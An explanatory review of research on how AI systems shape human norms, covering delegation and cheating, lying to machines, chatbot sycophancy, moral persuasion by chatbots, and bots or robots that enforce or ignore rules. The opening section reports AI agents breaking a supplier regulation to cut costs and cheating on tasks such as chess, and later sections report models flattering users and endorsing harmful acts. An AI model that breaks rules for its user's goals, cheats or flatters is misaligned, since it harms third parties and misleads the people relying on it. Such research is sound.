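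An agent given a vague goal can also break a rule that its user never mentioned. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. A state regulation required environmentally certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order that cost $2,800 elsewhere. Across all conditions, the models obeyed the rule between 43.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time.

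When the rule was a command with no stated penalty, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. When the researchers added that a fine of $2,400 was possible but unlikely, five models still obeyed every time, but compliance fell from 100 per cent to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 per cent for Gemma 4. Okamoto and colleagues liken this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for it, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Requests from managers to save money also led to many violations.

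A manager who asks such an assistant for the best deal can therefore profit from a broken law without having thought of breaking it. But she would find it hard to claim ignorance if she read the assistant's reasoning, which mentioned the rule in 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations. Performance targets can also lead agents to break rules. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), twelve models under pressure to meet a target violated ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates from 0 to 62.8 per cent.

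*CheatBench* (2026) tested nine agents and found that adding "Don't cheat!" to a task could greatly reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Agents that rarely cheated at one kind of task often cheated at another. Cheating at chess also fell sharply when one sentence of the instructions was changed to ask agents to demonstrate "chess ability with other players" rather than beat the best chess programs.

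These tests all measure what agents do with an instruction. None of them repeats the comparison of people giving instructions through rules, examples and goals, so the evidence that vague goals lead people to request more cheating still comes mainly from Köbis, Engelmann and their colleagues, two of whom worked on both papers.

### Lying to a machine

A machine can also make lying easier just by replacing the person who would have heard the lie. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results, and paid them 2 Swiss francs for each success they reported. Some reported to an experimenter in a voice call or a text chat. Others filled in an online form or spoke to an automated system that used recordings of the experimenters' voices.

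Honest reports would average 50 per cent successes. Students reported about 54 per cent in the calls and 56 per cent in the chat, but 62 per cent on the form and 60 per cent to the automated voice. If nobody understated their luck, students in the calls reported 7.6 per cent of their unsuccessful tosses as successes, and those using the form did so for 23.4 per cent. These percentages are shares of tosses, not of students. A summary from the University of Michigan School of Information gives similar figures, 9 and 22 per cent, as the shares of participants who cheated, which seems to be a misreading.

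Maréchal and colleagues conclude from the pattern of lies that the listener mattered because people care what the listener thinks of them. Students were almost three times as likely to claim eight or more successes when they reported to a machine than to a person, but claims of six or seven were about equally common with both. An honest person gets eight or more successes only about 5 per cent of the time, so such a claim looks suspicious, while six or seven does not. In a separate survey, people also said they would be less concerned about their image when reporting to a machine. The recorded human voice did not restore that concern.

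In a second experiment, new students reported one set of tosses and then chose whether to report another by call or through the form. About half chose each. For every extra success a student had claimed in the first set, the probability of choosing the form rose by about 4 percentage points. Some of those successes were luck, so the tendency to choose the form was probably stronger among actual cheats. Unlike the participants who could delegate their die rolls, these students do seem to have looked for a way to hide their cheating.

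Two earlier studies found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer, though Maréchal and colleagues argue that those studies varied both whether a person was present and whether voice was used. The effect of a machine also depends on what it replaces. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that signalled awareness of the situation than they did alone. Adding a machine to an unstaffed counter might therefore make customers more honest, even if replacing a clerk with one would make them less honest.

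### A changed norm or an excuse

People look for an excuse when they still recognise the rule they are breaking, and most of the evidence on delegation and on reporting to machines fits that description. Participants who reported their own rolls were nearly all honest. Students held back from suspicious claims when a person was listening, which makes sense only if they expected that person to disapprove of lying. The form only meant that nobody was there to think badly of them at that moment; in Bicchieri's terms, it did not have to change what they believed others think one ought to do.

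The label "maximize cheating" is harder to interpret. It may have worked by taking away the user's excuse. But participants could also reasonably infer from a button marked "maximize profit" that the experimenters who put it there regarded profit as a legitimate aim. In that case, the "maximize cheating" label changed participants' beliefs about what others find acceptable, and the interface had already been shaping a small local norm. Köbis and colleagues did not report ratings of how appropriate each way of delegating was, which could help separate the two explanations.

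In a survey by Niszczota and Antoniou, people judged a language model's offers in the dictator game more harshly than a person's, which suggests that using a machine is not a socially accepted excuse for selfish decisions. The 1,153 respondents in Britain rated the model's decision as less appropriate for eight of the eleven ways of dividing £10, but they considered an equal split the most appropriate choice whoever decided. The ratings differed most when the recipient got £4, by 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

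The gap was nearly as wide, at 0.20, for the equal split. So respondents were not objecting only to greed, and may have disliked leaving such a decision to a model at all. In the ultimatum game, 1,505 Americans thought it no more appropriate to reject a stingy offer from a model than from a person. But they thought it more appropriate to reject a generous offer if it came from a model, even though the person refusing would lose most by it. Respondents thus seem to apply a different standard to machines without changing their standard of fairness.

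These ratings concern sharing, and people may be more forgiving when an assistant is slightly dishonest on a tax return. They may also object less to delegation in general than to particular results. Dvorak and colleagues found that participants generally considered it appropriate to openly let ChatGPT decide for them. When delegation was secret, participants handed over 41 per cent of their decisions and expected others to delegate often too. If people expect this of each other, leaving decisions to a machine could become normal, even if they still hold the user to the old rule about lying.

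## How chatbot advice changes moral judgement

Someone who asks a chatbot to pad an expense claim usually knows which rule she is bending. People also consult chatbots when they aren't sure whether they have done anything wrong. Suppose Anna promised to help a friend move house but stayed home because she was tired, and the friend has stopped speaking to her. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks who was in the wrong.

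Suppose a woman skips a favour she had promised because she needs rest, then asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. The answer could change her view in three ways. The chatbot might offer an argument, for instance that a promised favour lapses when it becomes too burdensome. If that persuades her, she should apply it to other promises too, including those people make to her. The chatbot might instead just reassure her that she needed the rest, in which case she can keep the rule about promises and decide that she didn't break it. Or she might take its answer as the verdict of an impartial judge who knows what most people think, which would change her normative expectation, her belief about what others think one ought to do.

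### Taking the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots affirm what their users have done. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three kinds of material: 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. They used only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

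The models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51 per cent of those posts. WYSU's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes someone who left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Reddit users blamed the poster, but a model answered that leaving the rubbish on tree branches was perfectly reasonable. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts.

Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did. The figure seems to be the average of the results for the three kinds of material (48, 51 and 47), which would make it a difference in percentage points. A ratio would be undefined for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero by design.

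The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit post whose author had been blamed by Reddit users but not by GPT-4o. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Participants in all three experiments rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after endorsing replies than after critical ones.

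| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had settled views on them. A warm tone made no significant difference to either rating. It also did not matter whether the researchers attributed the reply to a person or an AI, although participants trusted the supposed person more. Leib and colleagues had found the same with advice to lie.

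These ratings measure what people intended to do, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of the letters written after critical replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent of those written after affirming replies.

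Some evidence suggests that people took the chatbot for an impartial judge. Participants often described the affirming model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the second experiment the replies influenced people more if they thought the adviser was objective. But participants were not assigned to see the adviser as objective, and some may have called it that because it had already convinced them.

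*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning people that a chatbot is biased weakens its influence, as it should if perceived impartiality matters. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with an affirming chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these banners added that this harms relationships. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither significantly changed people's sense of being right or their willingness to repair the conflict.

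This is a weak test of the idea, because the warnings reduced perceived objectivity only slightly (Cohen's *d* of 0.11). The warnings may also have slightly reduced people's sense of being right. The confidence intervals for that effect include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. Telling people that the chatbot was an AI, as some proposed laws would require, had no measurable effect.

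### Criticism, neutrality and no advice

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, every adviser took a side, so the results can't show whether affirmation made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. If half the participants would have apologised in their letters without any advice, the affirming replies had no effect on the apology rate and the critical ones raised it by 25 percentage points. The researchers considered adding neutral replies but found that people often read these as approval.

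Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare affirmation with neutrality. In their study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either an affirming or a neutral chatbot. Those who had the affirming one did not blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The study measured different outcomes from Cheng and colleagues', but it suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the gap they found. If so, a chatbot that will disagree with people might make them readier to apologise than they would have been on their own.

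*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers the broadest comparison between chatbot advice and no advice. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included the dictator game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then either decided straight away or chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes first.

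About 62 per cent of the considerations the chatbots raised supported the way the participant was leaning. Yet the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. People leaning towards a higher choice moved down by 0.11 and people leaning towards a lower one moved up by 0.10. The effect did not differ significantly between moral decisions and others. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82 per cent had expected the chatbots to move people further apart.

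Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things people have overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after chatting. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their leaning, 77 per cent of the considerations it raised supported that leaning, and the conversations no longer had a significant effect in either direction. So affirmation did influence people, but with the ordinary chatbot, the information had a stronger effect.

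That result may not apply to Anna's quarrel. A person deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger has no past conduct to defend. Anna wants to hear that she behaved well, and the chatbot has only her account of what happened. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves expect affirmation to influence people more when their identity or self-regard is at stake.

Anna may overlook how the evening seemed to her friend. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Including that point of view may be what makes advice useful. Similarly, the messages that Claggett, Kraut and Shirado's system suggested helped opponents cooperate only when the messages took account of the relationship.

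### Newer models

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four newer ones in April and May 2026, using 1,000 conflicts from the same Reddit forum. They presented each conflict twice, once as told by the original poster, whom the forum had judged not to blame, and once as told by the other party. Each time, the model had to answer in one word whether the writer was to blame. The table shows how often each model told both parties they were not to blame.

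| Model | In the consumer app | Through the developers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |

Three of the four models gave more flattering verdicts in their public apps than through the developers' interface. Researchers mostly test models through that interface, so they may often underestimate how much chatbots flatter the public. Klem and Peters suspect that companies add instructions to their apps to make the chatbot warmer, but they could not check this.

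Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because a model that judged nobody to be at fault would also clear both sides. The figures are also not comparable with the 51 per cent in the earlier study, which counted endorsements in free-form replies. Klem and Peters also collected free-form replies to posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and reported that the apps accepted the poster's framing in 59 to 93 per cent of cases. Those rates are probably too high. GPT-4o scored the replies, and in a sample of 100 it counted 53 as accepting the framing, while two human raters counted 31 and 36.

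Newer models may score differently again. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default while the tests were still running.

### The commercial incentive

Companies have a reason to keep some flattery, because users like it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than critical ones and were about 13 per cent more inclined to return to the affirming model. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the affirming one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

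Developers also train models partly on users' ratings, so users' preference for agreement can make a model more flattering even if nobody at the company intends it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the market is unlikely to correct the problem and propose that regulators require companies to test models for flattery before releasing them.

Users will tolerate only so much flattery, though. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter people so extravagantly that many called it unusable. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, many users complained that it lacked the personality they had grown attached to, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

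Conlon and Schwardmann's participants likewise found the extra-flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent the participants' opening messages to 54 other models. All of them favoured the side the user was leaning towards, but models released since 2024 showed no significant trend towards more flattery. Companies may therefore have settled near the level of flattery that users prefer, though that could still be too much for someone who needs to hear that she owes a friend an apology.

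### Chatbots that argue for a moral position

A chatbot can also argue for a view that the user doesn't hold. In an early experiment, Krügel and colleagues (2023) showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had given contradictory answers, so some participants read advice in favour and others read advice against. Their judgements tended to follow the advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much the advice influenced them.

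Two experiments from 2026 used real conversations and checked whether the effect lasted. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed them for five minutes each with a chatbot that secretly tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. After rating the other four, they chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

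| | Before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report effects of *d* = 0.74 to 1.58 immediately after the conversations, and growth over the next two weeks. Calculated with the usual formula from their averages and standard deviations, the immediate effects are smaller, at about 0.45 for leniency and 0.95 for strictness. The further change over the two weeks was not statistically significant.

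The design makes a lasting effect hard to establish, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. The researchers checked for this by looking separately at high ratings among the acts that participants had not discussed. These held steady straight after the chat, which supports an immediate effect. Two weeks later, however, they had fallen too, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between the two had narrowed. Showing that an effect remained would require comparing the first and last ratings in these matched groups, which the paper does not do.

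Thinking about an act for five minutes may itself make people's views of it less extreme, whatever the chatbot argues. Conlon and Schwardmann saw the same movement towards the middle with chatbots that had no such instructions.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. But a person can recognise persuasion and still like the persuader, and the researchers do not report asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. People's views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less than their views on how immoral the acts were. Arguments for leniency had no significant effect on punishment, so even a real change in moral judgement might have little effect on the sanctions that help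 to sustain a norm.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of a lasting change in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other from outcomes, favouring whatever did the most good overall. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and, after each, judged whether the harmful act in it was appropriate.

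In half the dilemmas the harm would do more good than bad, as when breaking a man's arm would stop him setting off a bomb. In the other half it would not, as when breaking his arm would only stop him throwing paint. Somebody who cares about outcomes should answer the two kinds differently, while somebody who follows a rule against harm should reject both. The standard method uses this to calculate two scores:

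- Outcome score: U = (share of harmful acts rejected when they do little good) − (share rejected when they do more good than bad)
- Rule score: D = (share rejected when they do more good than bad) ÷ (1 − U)

A person who rejects 9 of 10 harmful acts that do little good, and 6 of 10 that do more good than harm, has an outcome score of 0.3 and a rule score of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Because the scores are separate, a person can become more attentive to outcomes without becoming less attached to rules.

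In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. The table gives standardised scores.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Outcome-based | Outcome score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Roughly 70 to 80 per cent of each shift remained after two weeks. Neither group changed significantly on the other score, so practice with the dilemmas can't easily explain the results. A second experiment, with 274 people, included a group that had no chatbot. The rule-based chatbot raised the rule score by *d* = 0.77 relative to that group, and the outcome-based one raised the outcome score by *d* = 0.67.

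Lyu and colleagues infer that participants had internalised the principles. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas every time, so two weeks later some may simply have remembered their earlier conclusions.

In the second experiment, participants also rated 11 proposed policies that no chatbot had discussed, and their ratings suggest that the change went further. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, and people with higher rule scores gave less support to almost all the policies, including abortion rights, firearm restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues think that rule-minded people avoid responsibility for changes that might violate a value. Alternatively, people who had just rejected a series of harmful acts may have kept saying no. The outcome-based chatbot had no comparable effect on support for the policies.

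### From private judgement to a shared norm

Chatbots that argue for one moral position could move many people in the same direction, particularly if they take advice from the same few models. The judgements of Lyu and colleagues' participants did shift in the same direction. But the researchers asked participants only for their own judgements, not what they expected of each other. Someone who becomes more willing to sacrifice one person for five may still expect others to disapprove.

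Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to guess what share of the others had chosen a high or a low option, and a correct guess could earn a bonus. After people who had leaned in opposite directions talked to the ordinary chatbot, their guesses were closer together by 0.11 standard deviations, a small change in empirical expectations. The experiment did not measure what participants thought others would approve of.

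Affirmation works differently, because it pushes each user towards her own side. Suppose Anna's friend also asks a chatbot about the quarrel. If it tells each of them that she was not at fault, as ChatGPT-5.3 did in 45 per cent of the conflicts Klem and Peters studied, Anna becomes surer that she was entitled to stay at home and her friend becomes surer that Anna was not. On average, the two are no more tolerant of broken promises than before. They still hold the same rule about promises, but they find it harder to agree on what it requires.

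If this happened often, it could still weaken the norm of keeping promises. By apologising, Anna would show her friend that she accepts the rule and knows she broke it. People who receive fewer apologies have less evidence that others believe in keeping promises, and may become less inclined to keep their own. This is a conjecture, since no one seems to have given advice to both sides of a real quarrel in an experiment and followed what happened between them.

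Anna might also have taken the quarrel to a mutual friend, who could have told her to say sorry. People learn what others expect of them partly through such conversations. In another of Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Compared with those who had talked to a neutral chatbot, those who had talked to an affirming one felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (*d* = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (*d* = 0.18).

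The researchers then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Compared with users of a neutral chatbot, users of an affirming one had a weaker preference for taking their problems to friends and family rather than to the AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with them.

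## What happens when agents state rules, enforce them or let breaches pass

A lifeguard who whistles at a boy for running beside a pool stops him and reminds everyone else that running is against the rules. If she watches him run and does nothing, the other swimmers may conclude that nobody minds. Her silence is stronger evidence of this than her absence would be, because she could have objected. Enforcement therefore affects normative expectations as well as the consequences of breaking a rule.

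Some online programs post rules, delete comments and reply to abuse. People may not care what a program thinks, so they learn about a norm from its reprimand only if they believe it represents somebody, such as the members of a forum or the company that runs the program. They take its failure to object as approval only if they believe it could have recognised the breach. An assistant that understands an insult and answers cheerfully could therefore seem to approve of it.

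### Posting a forum's rules

Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, describes a large field experiment he ran with the volunteer moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum that then had 13.5 million subscribers. He published the full results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019. For 29 days, a notice appeared at the top of some discussions but not others. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice said that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, and added that "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators changed the forum's code so that they could not see which discussions had the notice, to keep it from affecting how they judged comments.

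The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. A newcomer's comment had a 52.5 per cent chance of complying with the rules without the notice, and about 8 percentage points more with it. The notice also raised the number of newcomers' comments by 70 per cent on average, although some had feared that strict rules would deter them.

Without the notice, a discussion might attract 100 comments from newcomers, about 53 of them acceptable. If both averages applied, the notice would raise the total to 170, about 103 of them acceptable. Unacceptable comments would also rise, from about 47 to about 67. Matias acknowledges that the moderators may have had more comments to remove.

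The reason the notice worked is less clear. Some newcomers may have learned from it that the forum banned jokes. Others may have learned that members disapproved of abuse, or seen that with 1,200 moderators they were unlikely to get away with it. The software could observe only people who commented, so the notice may also have attracted more careful people without changing how anyone wrote. Because the results combine all kinds of removed comments, they don't show whether abuse fell or only jokes did.

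A reminder without enforcement may do less. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages, including some about what others do and what others approve of, on 4,081 people who were about to enter a simulated newsfeed. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. Newcomers to r/science, by contrast, read a specific rule from the people who enforced it, just above where they were about to write.

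### Rebuking people who use slurs

In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) studied reprimands aimed at individuals. He searched Twitter for people who had directed a racist slur at another user and often used offensive language. He excluded anyone he could tell was a minor, was joking with a friend or was not a white man, which left 242. Within a day of the slur, an account he controlled replied to everyone outside the control group, reminding them that such language hurts real people.

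Munger calls these accounts bots, though he chose their targets by hand. They all used the same cartoon face, with lighter or darker skin, and a name that suggested a white or a black man. Some had at most 10 followers and others had at least 500, which Munger had bought. He expected a rebuke to work best when it came from someone who seemed influential and seemed to belong to the offender's own group.

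Only the white accounts with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. Compared with the control group, the people they rebuked used it 0.26 fewer times a day over the first week, 0.16 fewer over the first two weeks and 0.11 fewer over the first month. After two months Munger found no significant effect.

The monthly figure includes the first week, so it overstates how well the effect lasted. A reduction of 0.26 slurs a day comes to about 1.8 over the first week, and 0.11 a day comes to about 3.3 over 30 days. That leaves a reduction of 1.5 over the remaining 23 days, or about 0.07 a day, a quarter of the initial effect.

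Each group had only about 50 people, and some closed their accounts, made them private or were banned. Munger counted these people as using no slurs. This may have made the successful accounts look more effective than they were, because 18 per cent of the people they rebuked dropped out, compared with 4 per cent of those rebuked by black accounts with many followers. When he assumed instead that the missing people had kept using slurs as often as before, the estimates were only slightly smaller.

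Some rebukes may have backfired. About 30 per cent of the people rebuked replied, some with more abuse. Among those who showed their real name or face, a rebuke from a black account with few followers increased use of the slur by 0.28 a day in the first week. Only 84 people in the experiment showed their real name or face, and they were spread over five conditions, so this result needs repeating.

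Munger concludes that the successful rebukes changed people's beliefs about the norms of online behaviour. That would explain why the sender's apparent group and standing mattered. But he counted slurs and did not ask about beliefs, and the men may also have wanted to avoid another scolding. He had planned to look for effects on their networks, but this wasn't technically feasible, so the experiment can't show what onlookers learned.

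It also shows little about how people respond to correction by a machine, since only three of the 242 accused the accounts of being bots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, studied an enforcer that was openly a bot. They built a copy of the Chinese discussion site Zhihu and recruited 52 people, aged 18 to 27, who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. The participants saw hateful posts about groups such as nurses and Koreans. The language model GPT-5 replied to each post under the name Civilbot, with a label showing that the account belonged to the platform.

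Participants rated the replies 3.33 out of 5 for credibility but 2.84 for the strength of their reasons. Replies that offered facts or arguments did better than those that expressed sympathy or condemnation. One participant said of the bot's declarations of solidarity, "it's just typing words". Many participants still thought the bot was expressing the community's norms, and some found this reassuring.

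Participants became only slightly more confident about answering hate speech and slightly more willing to do so. A weak reply from the bot discouraged some people and provoked others into writing a better one. In interviews, some said the bot had given them arguments to use, and others said it had spared them the trouble of replying. This last reaction should worry anyone who wants to strengthen a norm, because if people leave objections to the bot, onlookers will see fewer people object.

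Wang and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the same replies from a person or saw no reply, so even the slight changes may have other causes.

In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) report a pre-registered experiment on Twitter in which a language model tailored replies to each hateful post. The replies did not reduce hate speech and may have made it worse. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) called the effect of machine-written replies on real social media platforms unknown, although this experiment had already tested it.

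### A robot that asks which computer to knock over

An agent can also unintentionally weaken a norm by asking a clarifying question. If somebody asks for "the cup" and there are two, a robot should ask which one. But designers often have robots ask such questions before checking whether the request is acceptable. People normally ask for details only when the answer matters to them, so a robot that asks which of two people it should punch seems willing to punch one of them, even if its software would later refuse.

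In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019), 58 people watched videos of a robot in a laboratory. In one version, a man told the robot to knock over the computer, and it asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. In the other version, he told it to inspect the computer, and it asked the same question. Before and after the exchange, participants rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to knock a computer over.

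At first, the participants thought the action was clearly wrong, rating its permissibility at about 2 on average. After they saw the improper request and the robot's question, their ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than the other group's (95 per cent credible interval 0.5 to 1.6). They also became more likely to think that the robot would consider the action permissible. Although they only observed the exchange, they reacted much like people in an earlier experiment who had imagined talking to the robot themselves.

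However, the two videos differed in the man's request as well as in the robot's question. Someone who hears a lab member ask a robot to knock over a computer may reasonably suspect that the computer is broken or worthless. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request alone could have caused the change.

Their next experiment dealt with this problem by keeping the request the same. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) first changed the robot's software so that, before asking for clarification, it simulates every possible meaning of a request and discards those that would require a forbidden act. If several meanings remain, the robot asks only about those. If one remains, it says it will assume that meaning. If none remains, it explains why it cannot comply.

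In the new videos, a man alone in an office asked the robot to steal the cash box. The robot either asked whether he meant the green one or the red one, or said it could steal neither because stealing was forbidden. The 80 participants judged the theft less permissible after the refusal. Their ratings were 18.7 times more probable if the refusal lowered them than if it made no difference (the Bayes factor). Participants also thought the refusing robot was more intelligent and its answer more appropriate.

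This is better evidence that the robot's answer matters, but it doesn't show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it, because no participants saw the request without an answer. Right after watching a short video, participants also gave their own opinion of what the robot might do. They did not say what they thought other people would approve of, or whether they themselves would be more willing to steal.

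A refusal does not seem to need harsh words. In Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), *Tact in Noncompliance*, 58 people watched a robot teach two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give him a hint or to look for money in the absent student's wallet. The robot replied with a pointed question, such as whether the student was sure he should be asking, or with a rebuke that ended "It's wrong!"

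The wording of the robot's reply did not meaningfully change how permissible participants thought the request was. Jackson and colleagues suggest this is because neither reply implied that the robot was willing to comply. Rebuking the student for wanting a hint made the robot less likeable, but answering the request about the wallet too gently did not. A designer who is unsure how serious a breach is can therefore choose the milder objection.

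### Assistants that answer abuse meekly

For years, commercial voice assistants accepted insults. From 2011 until April 2019, Siri answered a user who called it a "bitch" with "I'd blush if I could", as HuffPost UK's *People Are Asking Alexa Depressingly Sexist Questions* recounts. Siri later replied, "I don't know how to respond to that". UNESCO used the old reply as the title of a report on gender and technology. According to MIT Technology Review, the report found that assistants almost never called a user's words inappropriate, however cruel.

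UNESCO was concerned that assistants with female voices teach people to expect women to put up with abuse. Assistants' replies to abuse are well documented, but they can't show that users treat women worse. *ConvAbuse* (2021) gives some evidence that a system's apparent gender affects the abuse it receives. A system with a female name and voice received significantly more sexual harassment than two text systems, one with a female-sounding name and one with no gender markers. The systems differed in other ways too, so the voice may not have been the cause.

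Researchers have mostly judged agents' replies to abuse by two measures, which can favour different designs. One is how appropriate people think the reply is. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked a large online sample to rate replies from existing systems, and polite refusals scored well with every group of raters.

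The other measure is whether the user offends again. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, compared several kinds of reply, including avoiding the subject, asking why the user had said it, showing empathy and objecting. They found that an agent should almost always steer the user to a new topic, and use the user's name if it knows it. The rate of repeat offences was 92 per cent with the kind of evasive reply that commercial assistants used, and the best combination reduced it to 43 per cent.

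*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) reports that, in an earlier test of Stanford's chatbot, using the person's name reduced repeat offences when the bot politely avoided the subject but increased them when it asked for an explanation. The researchers suspect that being asked by name to explain an insult makes people defend it.

A change of topic may end the abuse without telling the user that anything was wrong. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) likewise cautions against judging a reply by repeat offences alone. An agent could decline briefly and then change the subject.

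### Steering norms on purpose

Some researchers conclude that designers should deliberately choose how an agent influences norms, since it will influence them anyway. Jackson and Williams argue that everyday technologies help shape people's morality, and that talking robots may do so more than most because people treat them as social and moral beings. On this view, a designer who gives no thought to how a robot answers an improper request still affects what onlookers infer from the answer.

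The argument is strongest when a person has asked the agent to do something. The robot in the office has to respond to the request for the cash box, since even silence would be a response. But nobody had asked Munger's accounts for anything, and they could have stayed out of the conversation without seeming to approve of the slur. An agent is not justified in seeking out people to correct just because some influence is unavoidable.

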